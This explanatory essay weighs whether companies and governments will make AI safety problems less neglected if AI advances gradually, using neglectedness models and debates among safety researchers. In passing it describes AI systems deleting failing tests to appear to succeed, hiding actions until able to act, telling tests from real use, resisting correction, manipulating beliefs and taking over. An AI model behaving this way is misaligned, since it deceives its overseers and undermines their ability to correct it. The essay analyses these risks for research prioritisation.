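# Do markets and governments make AI safety problems less neglected if AI advances gradually?

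## What do takeoff speed and neglectedness mean?

AI safety is research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it focuses on catastrophe, in which systems more capable than people act in ways that nobody can correct. Much of this work comes from a safety community of researchers, funders and organisations whose main motive is preventing such an outcome, including some people who work inside AI companies. The community is small compared with the AI industry, and its members often argue about where their effort matters most.

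One of those arguments is that if AI becomes powerful over years, companies and governments will see the companies' products fail, and both may pay to fix the problems for their own reasons. A safety researcher might therefore do more good by preparing for a sudden change, when nobody else would have time to help. This argument depends on two ideas, takeoff speed and neglectedness, which people often use loosely.

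### Slow and fast takeoff

A takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches people and AI that far exceeds them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, say it begins when an AI system first comes near human ability across a wide range of tasks. They say it ends when AI far exceeds people in almost every area, or when AI systems do almost all economically productive work. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days. A slow takeoff, which many people call gradual, takes years or decades.

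The starting point is hard to identify in practice because AI does not reach human level on all tasks at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system may answer expert science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture.

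*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines takeoff speed by economic growth, which avoids having to measure intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow.

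The test is meant to capture the state of the world before the most powerful systems arrive. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already changed the economy by then, and Christiano expected very powerful AI to appear in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". In a fast takeoff, the world looks fairly normal until shortly before those systems arrive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who leans towards the fast view, responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended everything. Weaker systems would exist first, perhaps only hours earlier, but they might not have had much effect. In one of his examples, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it would have reason to act, so a small gain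 in ability could produce a very large change in behaviour.

He also doubted that economic output would reflect progress in AI at all. A system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to the economy if approval and manufacture still take months. That seems a fair objection to the test as a measure of technology. It is weaker if the aim is to know whether society will have had warning, since an AI that has barely affected the economy has probably given companies and governments less to react to.

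The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year, AI output triples every year, and world output is the sum of the two. Over four years, AI output rises from a little more than 1% of human output to match it, and the world economy more than doubles. In the fifth year it doubles again. Christiano's test counts this as a slow takeoff, though a government that took office at the start might still be in its second term at the end.

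Other writers have made the same complaint. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that many people who say "slow" mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a jerky one. In a review of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the blog Astral Codex Ten compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still dangerous to ski down. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within a year.

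Safety planning at Google DeepMind also distinguishes smoothness from speed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI's general abilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most kinds of task.) They do not assume any limit on how fast AI progresses in calendar time, because AI that does research could speed up the development of better AI.

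Who will solve safety problems depends at least as much on how long AI progress takes as on how smooth it is. A laboratory can test each model before it builds the next one, even if the models come quickly. But if a parliament needs two years to pass a law, smoother progress doesn't shorten that time.

### What can go wrong, and who would notice

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. A coding assistant that repairs a program when asked is aligned in that task. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims they did not intend, as when the assistant deletes the tests the program was failing so that the program appears to work. Misuse is harm by people who use an AI system as a tool, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack a power grid.

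Definitions of misalignment differ on whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues limit the term to cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they stretch "knowingly" to include a bias learned in training. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, as a tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

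Misalignment and misuse call for different remedies, and progress on one need not help with the other. For example, an assistant that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a criminal unless something else stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without that side effect are possible in principle.

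Shah and colleagues also list two other sources of harm. A system may cause harm by mistake, such as by overloading a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Harm may also result from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. A budget for "AI safety" can fund work on any of the four, which is a reason to check what a company or ministry is paying for before counting its money towards preventing misalignment.

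Failures of each kind can be visible or hidden. A visible failure is one that users, testers or the press notice and can trace to the AI system. If a chatbot threatens a customer, for example, the customer can post the conversation online. A hidden failure is one that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. Shah and colleagues give an example in which a system confidently gives an answer that withstands its human overseers' scrutiny, although the system has the information that the answer is wrong. Misuse can also stay hidden, since a fraud victim may never learn that a model wrote the letter.

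Testing before release should reveal some hidden failures, but according to Bengio and colleagues, this has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use. Better tests can make hidden failures visible, but tests that used to work can also miss failures in more capable models.

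A slow takeoff would also give researchers a period in which they could see the threat much more clearly, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the researchers' work several times more valuable. They use the word nearsightedness for the handicap of working on a problem before anyone knows what form it will take. For instance, a researcher who spent years on safeguards for AI built from hand-written rules might find that few of them carry over to systems that learn from data.

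### Neglectedness and counterfactual impact

The idea of neglectedness comes from the ITN framework, a method for choosing among good causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The method comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. The wiki entry *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the charitable funder that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also wrote with Ord on takeoff, gave the framework a quantitative form in late 2014.

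*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem would go away if people doubled the effort they put into it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. The framework includes neglectedness because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so a latecomer to a crowded problem usually finds less left to do.

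Suppose a town's pavements have frozen overnight, and at six in the morning a resident has one bag of grit to spread. Ice on the high street is an important problem because thousands of people will walk there that day, and a tractable one because grit works on ice. It also looks neglected at six because nobody has gritted the street yet, but the council's lorry does so at seven every icy morning. No lorry ever grits the footpath behind the health centre, which perhaps forty people use each day, many of them unsteady on their feet.

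The resident's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she spreads her grit and what happens if she stays in bed. On the high street, that difference is an hour of safer walking for a few early risers, while on the footpath it lasts all day. She would have misjudged this by counting who was at work at six o'clock, because the help that mattered had not arrived yet.

The lorry's timing can also reverse the answer. If it comes at ten, after the morning crowd has gone to work, gritting the high street at six prevents most of the falls. The resident therefore needs to know whether somebody else will deal with the problem before people start to slip, not just whether they will deal with it eventually.

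80,000 Hours scores neglectedness mainly by the money and staff that go directly to a problem now, and says it has no general way to account for problems that will attract far more effort later. It suggests looking at where resources are heading and asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve the problem anyway. For AI, neglectedness depends mostly on the answers to those questions. In this report, an AI safety problem is neglected if it receives few resources even after counting what others will spend on it before a solution is needed.

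Unintentional help also makes neglectedness hard to measure. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other goals. An AI company that makes its product more reliable to sell it may contribute to safety in the same indirect way, but a list of organisations with "safety" in their names would not include that work.

The result also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rate better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a cause look more or less pressing by defining it differently. The frozen town has a lorry, a depot and a budget for dealing with ice, but nothing for ice on the footpath. Likewise, AI safety as a whole may be getting crowded while only a handful of people work on some particular hidden failure.

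Neglect also doesn't prove that a problem deserves attention. Others may have left it alone for good reasons, for example because nobody can do much about it. Neglect is a better sign that a problem deserves attention when it comes from a difference in values. 80,000 Hours cites the interests of future generations as something society undervalues.

Counterfactual impact can even be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and revives the patient, but damages the patient's spine because of poor training. The bystander directly saved a life, but the patient would have recovered fully if the bystander had stood back.

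### December 2026

In December 2026, the world looks much like the early part of a gradual takeoff. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February, and the number has grown since. Developers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, and newspapers report it when AI agents misbehave. World output still grows by only a few per cent a year, so neither of the doublings in Christiano's test has happened. The public also sees only part of AI progress, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at those two companies worry about releasing such models at all. If one of these models fails inside the company,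 outsiders may hear of it only if the company or its staff tell them.

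## Why might others solve the safety problems of a gradual takeoff?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave an early version of the argument in 2014. In a slow takeoff, they wrote, people would see the danger approaching, and concern would spread far beyond specialists. They could easily imagine public support at least as strong as support for work on climate change. That could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

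The more people work on a problem, the less each additional researcher contributes. The next person to join adds 1% to the effort if a hundred people are preparing for a fast takeoff, but only 0.01% if ten thousand end up working on a slow one. How much less good that person does depends on how quickly returns diminish, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the difference was large enough to guide research, and advised safety researchers to generally focus on fast takeoff as a hedge against the worse case.

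Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave different advice to people who could affect the speed of the takeoff. These people should try to make it slow, because a slow takeoff would bring so much more help. For example, safety researchers had argued against building AI modelled on the brain because its workings would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that this difficulty might also stop such a system from improving itself quickly. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so brain-like AI was perhaps the better choice.

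Concern about AI risk has spread, although it took years. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), from a University of Chicago centre that polls economists, observed in September that AI risk "seems to have gone mainstream". Some current and former Anthropic employees had said they believed AI might wipe out humanity, and the media reported this. However, the 2014 prediction was about safety work, and news coverage is much easier to produce. The coverage also began with a warning from insiders, whereas the argument suggests it would begin with a failing product.

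### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2017 that society already keeps firms, cities and armies mostly in check, even though they are stronger than any individual and in some ways smarter. Owners who lose control of a firm lose their investment and may have to pay for the damage. Courts can punish the firm, customers can leave it, and people who disapprove can refuse to deal with it. Hanson expects law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain AI in the same way.

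Hanson makes an exception for "foom", in which one AI system suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Courts and competitors could no longer restrain it, so everything would depend on its original design. Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, and if it doesn't happen, he sees little reason for outsiders to put much effort into AI control now.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that ran the whole firm might stop obeying the investors, but investors have dealt with rebellious managers before, and an AI seizing control of one company is no great threat to anyone else. Bystanders have more reason to worry about other people's cars, planes and nuclear plants, and Hanson relies on liability insurance to cover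 their losses from these.

Insurance works for car crashes because the insurer, the courts and usually the victim are still there afterwards. It offers much less protection against the catastrophes that worry the safety community, which could leave nobody to pay or collect a claim.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson also argued that a sudden arrival of AI would call for earlier work than a gradual one. If AI will arrive in a single jump, on average two centuries from now, the chance is about half a per cent in any year, including the next one, and somebody has to prepare now because there would be no warning. If AI comes through many small steps, it might arrive 10% sooner or later than expected, so most of the work can wait until it is closer.

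If people wait, they will know more about the problem and have more money to spend on it. Hanson compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Most technologies, such as cars, fail on a small scale first, so engineers can learn from real accidents. Engineers can also study accidents that have never happened, such as a particular pipe bursting in a nuclear plant, but they need a concrete design to do so. Hanson told AI Impacts that a hundred people were probably enough for abstract thinking about future AI, and that even ten might be. He feared that if more people worked on it, the public would come to treat the subject as a false alarm and ignore it when the danger was real.

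Other economists are less willing to wait. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nobel laureate Roger Myerson urges people to study AI's possible effects now, so that they don't discover any harm "only after it is too late to avert".

Hanson's case for waiting depended largely on how far away advanced AI was. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he advised waiting to start serious work until there were actual systems with actual faults. Many such systems exist in December 2026, so the advice to wait mostly no longer applies, even for someone who accepts his reasoning. His claim that owners will fix their own systems doesn't depend on the date, and it matters more now that the systems exist.

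*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes a later version of that claim. Hanson expected the move to an economy dominated by AI to take roughly a decade, which he thought was "plenty of time" for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. In the comments, one reader argued that businesses track revenue closely and would soon investigate if unhappy customers left. Another, who writes software, replied that products are full of bugs and that tracking revenue leads companies to fix only the bugs whose cost they can measure. They watch their payment and registration pages carefully but can miss faults elsewhere.

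### Baumann on incentives and later resources

Companies also have a simpler reason to fix their AI, since customers have little use for a system that doesn't reliably do what they want. Tobias Baumann, who researches how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, made this point as part of a broader case for optimism in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* (2018). He was about 90% confident that developers would solve the alignment problem, or 80% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed. By "narrow" he meant alignment with the operators' broad intentions. An AI aligned in this sense could still have faults like those in ordinary software, but usually not catastrophic ones.

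Baumann agreed that alignment looked neglected in 2018, but he expected huge resources to go into it if the problem turned out to be serious. He also thought later researchers would be better equipped, perhaps with help from AI systems somewhat weaker than the ones they were trying to align. If AI arrived gradually, or as many separate systems, developers could test it and fix faults as they found them instead of solving every problem in advance, which he thought humanity was very bad at.

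Baumann expected the money to produce a solution because developers can choose an AI's structure and goals, whereas an employer cannot redesign an employee's mind. Developers need only one of many possible approaches to work, and nobody is trying to stop them from finding it. Misuse is harder in this respect because it involves people who want to cause harm. Baumann saw alignment as an engineering problem, unlike climate change, which he thought remained unsolved despite plenty of attention because it is difficult to get countries to cooperate.

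The comparison with employees seems too generous to developers. Developers choose how to train a system, but they cannot directly specify the goals it ends up with, as the coding assistant that deletes its tests shows.

If alignment will probably succeed anyway, altruists may do more good elsewhere. Baumann suggested persuading people to care about a wider range of beings, improving AI policy, preventing misuse, and guarding against the worst outcomes that even an aligned AI could cause. He accepted that alignment work can still make sense as preparation for an unlikely failure, but he doubted that alignment was the most important influence on how much suffering the future would contain.

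### Shlegeris on what industry will miss

Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that in a fast takeoff the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so people who worry about catastrophe will probably do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, he wrote, weaker systems will already have shown many of the problems, and industry will do a lot of work on them. He concluded that the safety community should then think of itself as working with a larger group of future researchers, who may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. It should predict what they will leave undone and help with that.

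One of Shlegeris's examples was debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He had come to think that developers would try simple versions of it without encouragement from the safety community, and that they would also use existing models to help evaluate new ones. The people who proposed such methods had still helped by working out how far the methods could go, and it was unclear whether developers would ever take them that far.

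Choosing a research project in a slow takeoff therefore partly means predicting what company researchers will find obvious, and when. The safety community still has plenty to do. Some readers thought it had even more to do than Shlegeris allowed, because training might conceal the important problems or research might take too long. Another reader objected that people with no special concern about catastrophe already did most alignment research, so the safety community did a smaller share of it than Shlegeris assumed, even before any takeoff.

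A rough research note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, applies similar reasoning to the date when AI can fully automate AI research. If that happens in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, governments and philanthropists will have had more time to learn about the danger, and the takeoff will probably be slower. The world is then more likely to deal with the risk of an AI takeover "without our involvement".

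Even so, the note does not recommend that everyone prepare for 2027. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if the automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. Leaving aside which date is more likely, preparing for 2027 would therefore be better only if it reduced the risk of takeover by more than 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point that preparing for 2035 would. The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders may do better to aim for about 2035, since new organisations need time to grow. A slow takeoff might also give funders years to pay for AI researchers of roughly human ability, which would let them spend far more money usefully.

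### The premises

The argument that others will do the work has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Failures appear early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. People who are able to fix the failures notice them.
3. Those people have reasons to fix them.
4. The fixes carry over to more capable systems.
5. There is time to find and apply the fixes before a catastrophe.
6. Extra early work by the safety community therefore adds little.

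The conclusion holds only for problems that satisfy all five premises. A chatbot insulting customers is probably such a problem, but a system behaving well until it is strong enough to resist correction is not, because there is no early failure for anyone to notice. The argument may therefore be right about one safety problem and wrong about another in the same AI system.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument depends mainly on people noticing the danger and having time to respond. They expect a worried society to help, even if companies have no commercial reason to. Their conclusion is also comparative, so they could still prefer research on a fast takeoff if a slow one brought only ten times as much safety work as a fast one would.

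Hanson's argument assumes that failures will appear early and that owners will have reasons to fix them. He values extra time mainly because it brings more knowledge and money. Baumann uses all the premises and is the most explicit about why the work should succeed. Shlegeris accepts that many failures will appear early and that companies will work on them, but he doubts this will solve every problem. He therefore looks for the safety problems that would remain, while Baumann moves on to other problems.

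### Wei Dai's replies

Hanson had written that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI now. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, answered both Hanson and Baumann in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). He gives four other reasons, none of which requires a single AI to take over the world.

He doubts property rights would survive once AIs were far more capable than people. This is an objection to Hanson's trust in law and competition, which work only while people can enforce the rules. He also expects alignment to be expensive, both to design and to run. If the first human-level AIs on the market aren't aligned, aligned ones may never catch up. Developers would then have a reason not to work on the problem, contrary to the premise that they have reasons to fix it.

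He also argues that AIs might take over the economy before anyone has solved alignment, in a transition that is slow by their standards but quick by human ones. Superintelligent AI might also follow soon after human-level AI has made the difficulty of alignment obvious, leaving little time to solve it. Superintelligent systems could be very good at changing what people believe and value, so a person might keep their property but lose control of their own mind.

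Wei Dai argued in a January 2019 reply to Baumann that an owner can make money from an AI that shares none of the owner's aims by rewarding it when it helps, much as people get useful work from others who have different values. The rewards give the AI a reason to cooperate for now, but nothing ensures that it will cooperate once it no longer needs them. A commercially successful fix may therefore not work for a more capable system.

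Baumann answered that an owner who cared about the long term would be making a mistake by buying an AI without lasting alignment. He argued that customers with enough information would demand lasting alignment, which would give companies an incentive to supply it. But he conceded that customers might struggle to tell whether an AI had it, and called this a potentially serious problem. This weakens his case considerably, because companies have that incentive only if customers can recognise lasting alignment.

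Wei Dai also did not think that many AI systems would be safer than one, because an economy of AIs might be harder to control than a single system. Baumann replied that a fault in one of many systems would leave time to react, though he agreed that many systems might not be safer overall. Wei Dai also objected to Baumann's change of priorities, because if AI came slowly enough for ordinary methods to handle alignment, there would be more time to deal with the policy problems and misuse that Baumann wanted to work on instead.

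Another comment on Baumann's essay shows how a fix might stop working as AI gets stronger. Baumann's example was to train one network to predict what a person would approve of, and then train an AI to score highly on those predictions. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, replied that this works if the predictor is strong and the AI is weak. A stronger AI finds actions that the predictor wrongly rates highly, and the results can be worse than acting at random. Gleave still expected researchers to solve such problems, but thought they would need deliberate effort and better techniques than they had.

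Yudkowsky makes a more general objection in a story about dragons, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* describes as a reply to Shlegeris. A city raises a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn it down. The keepers can learn a lot from the young dragon, but they can't find out whether those lessons apply to the adult until it is strong enough to destroy the city. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. Shlegeris still thinks a few years with AI of roughly human ability would make a large difference, since people could study those systems and use them to help control stronger ones.

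How useful those years would be depends partly on whether many people can do the research at once. In the discussion with Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". If so, a hundred times as many researchers could do ten years' work in about five weeks. One commenter compared alignment to general relativity, saying that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered it fifty times as fast.

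Another commenter guessed that the output of a software project grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, 10,000 people would need five years to do what 100 people do in ten, because the logarithm of 10,000 is only twice the logarithm of 100. Adding people would help more if alignment required a single breakthrough that a small team could make, because each new team would be another chance to find it.

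Wei Dai argued to Baumann that if much of the work has to happen in sequence, starting early lets all of it finish sooner. Baumann thought that most alignment work could run in parallel and that later researchers would have the advantage of knowing what the AI looked like. Wei Dai was especially worried about the philosophical problems that the safest approaches seemed to involve. These might take a century to solve, in which case a clear warning ten years ahead would come far too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected to learn more from actual systems.

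Hanson's advice to save resources for later also suits money better than people. Saved money can grow, but keeping a researcher out of alignment today does not produce more researchers later. Wei Dai doubted that waiting made sense even for funders, because he expected that once the warning signs were clear, there would be plenty of money for alignment and a shortage of qualified people to spend it on.

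## Does more work by others lower the value of an extra researcher?

The case for leaving safety work to others in a slow takeoff depends on each researcher mattering less as more people join. That follows if extra effort has diminishing returns and the newcomer does the same kind of work as everyone else, but neither condition always holds.

### Logarithmic returns

In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt points out that we can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but nobody can estimate, even to the nearest factor of ten, the resources needed to develop fusion power or write down a concrete description of human values. Alignment seems to be a problem of unknown difficulty too.

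He treats such a problem as having a threshold. Work achieves nothing until the total reaches a certain amount, and at that point it solves the whole problem. Nobody knows the amount in advance. When people are unsure even of its order of magnitude, he suggests assuming that each doubling of the total work has the same chance of reaching it. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y units of work, the chance of success after r units is

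ln(r/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve gives the chance that one extra unit makes the difference:

1 ÷ (r × ln(y/x))

The logarithm in the second formula doesn't depend on how much work people do, so the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/r. If people do a hundred times as much work, an extra unit is worth a hundredth as much.

Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 100 and a million researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in work within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. If the world does 1,000 researcher-years in time, it has a 25% chance of success, and one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of making the difference. If the world does 100,000, it has a 75% chance of success, and one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 920,000 chance of making the difference. The extra researcher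 matters less in the second case because the world is already much more likely to succeed.

Here r covers all work done before the deadline, including work that hasn't started yet. A year of research adds one year to the final total whether it happens early or late, provided that doing it early doesn't change how much work other people do.

The 1/r rule also explains why neglectedness has so much influence when people compare causes. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, neglectedness can vary by a factor of a million in 80,000 Hours' scores, but tractability should rarely vary by more than a factor of 100. Suppose doubling the work on a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the work, for the same 10%, and few problems that people seriously consider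 are that hard.

The rule is meant for problems people know little about, so it can fail once they know more. A commenter on the same essay gives the COVID-19 vaccine as an example. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of producing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Other problems have no diminishing returns. If a yard is full of rubbish, the tenth lorryload costs about as much to remove as the first.

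Alignment could have a large minimum cost, like the vaccine. For example, if researchers can test a method only on the largest models, a small group without access to them may achieve much less than the formula predicts.

### AI soon and AI later

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies the 1/r rule to the date when AI arrives. It compares safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone thought the later period much more likely. But if AI came in the earlier period, fewer people would have had time to work on safety, so each of them would matter more.

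His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

Relevance accounts for nearsightedness, meaning that it is harder to aim work at AI further in the future. For example, people in 2015 had a better idea of what AI might look like in 2025 than in 2065.

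Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to estimate each ratio. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that work aimed at the earlier date was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work in total if AI came later. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less likely.

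This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. His second model assumes instead that a field grows exponentially because of its own past work. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so it no longer matters how many researchers will join in the meantime.

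In the second model, the value of an extra researcher depends on the size of the field today, because one person adds a larger percentage to a smaller field. The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on AI arriving later as on AI arriving soon. The ratio of the value of soon work to that of later work therefore becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work.

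Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates varied widely; those for the ratio of total work, for instance, ran from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He drew fairly modest conclusions, mainly that neither kind of work was better than the other by several orders of magnitude. He warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

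The safety field has grown roughly exponentially, as the second model assumes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The technical workforce fits a growth rate of 21% a year since 2010. The number of altruists more generally seems to have grown at a similar rate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the published form of the research note on when AI research becomes fully automated, estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year.

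However, we can't tell from these figures what caused the growth. If earlier safety researchers recruited and trained the later ones, the second model is roughly right. If people joined because they saw AI improving, most of them would have joined anyway, and the first model is closer. A slow takeoff should lead more people to join for this latter reason, because it gives them more time to see AI improving.

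### Fast and slow takeoff

The first model can also compare work on a fast takeoff with work on a slow one. Cotton-Barratt did not use it this way in 2015, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

Suppose the odds of a fast takeoff are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. Suppose also that work aimed at a fast takeoff is half as relevant, because researchers have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like, and that a slow takeoff attracts a hundred times as much safety work. An extra researcher would then do about 5.6 times as much good (1/9 × 0.5 × 100) by preparing for a fast takeoff as by preparing for a slow one.

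Most of that hundredfold increase would have to come from companies and governments outside the safety community, and they may work on quite different problems. At 21% a year, the technical safety field would grow less than sevenfold in a decade and take about 24 years to grow a hundredfold.

Work counts in the model only as far as it is relevant. Suppose 2% of the work in a slow takeoff is relevant to the problems that could cause a catastrophe, while the rest makes products more polite, more accurate or harder to use for fraud. Those problems then get only twice as much work as in a fast takeoff. The ratio falls to 1/9 × 0.5 × 2, or about 0.11, so work on the slow takeoff is about nine times as valuable as work on the fast one.

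| Share of slow-takeoff work that bears on catastrophe | Relevant work, compared with a fast takeoff | Value of fast-takeoff work ÷ value of slow-takeoff work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 times | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50 times | 2.8 |
| 18% | 18 times | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.56 |
| 2% | 2 times | 0.11 |

With these assumptions, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the relevant share is 18%. Two researchers who agree about the odds, the deadline and the total amount of work could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much of companies' safety work is relevant to catastrophe. The odds of a fast takeoff still matter, because the break-even share drops to 2% if fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely.

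The low share of work on neglected problems makes an extra researcher more valuable only if they work on those problems. Making chatbots more polite, for example, is part of the other 98%, which already has plenty of people and does not prevent a catastrophe.

The share is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about who counts as a safety researcher. The 2025 count included only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, which surprised some readers. It was meant to cover teams working full time on technical safety or on understanding how models work. One reader noticed that its estimates for earlier years were consistently higher than those in the previous count, and suggested that the latest figures might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Including every engineer who makes an AI product more reliable would give a much larger workforce, but a smaller share of its work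 would bear on catastrophe. The value of an extra researcher therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to study.

### Substitutes and complements

The calculation so far adds everyone's relevant work together, as if a company researcher and a nonprofit researcher were interchangeable. Sometimes they are. If both are looking for a way to stop a model from flattering its users, the second solution adds little to the first. Their efforts are then substitutes, meaning that more of one lowers the value of the other. Efforts are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, as when one group writes software and another finds its security holes.

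Suppose work by industry can substitute for work by the safety community, and total output is ln(C + I), where C is the amount of community work and I is the amount of industry work. The marginal value of community work is then 1/(C + I). If C is 1, this value is 1/101 when I is 100 and 1/401 when I is 400, so four times as much industry work makes an extra unit of community work worth about a quarter as much.

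If the two are complements, output might instead be √(C × I). An extra unit of community work now adds output at a rate of ½√(I/C). With C still at 1, the rate is 5 when I is 100 and 10 when I is 400, so four times as much industry work makes the community's next unit worth twice as much. (The two formulas measure output in different units, so the 5 and the 1/101 aren't comparable. Only the direction of the change matters.)

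The square-root formula is too extreme for AI safety as a whole, because it implies that companies would achieve nothing if the safety community did no work. It is more plausible for particular pairs of tasks. A commenter on the essay *Against neglectedness* proposed the same formula for money and talent, to cover fields that gain money but not skilled people. If funding grows a hundredfold and the number of researchers stays the same, an extra researcher becomes ten times as valuable and an extra dollar a tenth as valuable. Wei Dai expected a slow takeoff to cause this kind of imbalance.

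Recent research on automating alignment work contains a good example of substitution. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy, by inventing training methods and data that would not make the models much less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

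In the same study, 28 experienced researchers also designed methods for these faults, but the agents' best methods performed better. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as starting points did not improve the results, so for these faults an extra human idea added almost nothing to the agents' work. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the researchers, who had at most eight hours each and only one attempt. Still, a company that can run many such agents has little need to hire another person for this particular job.

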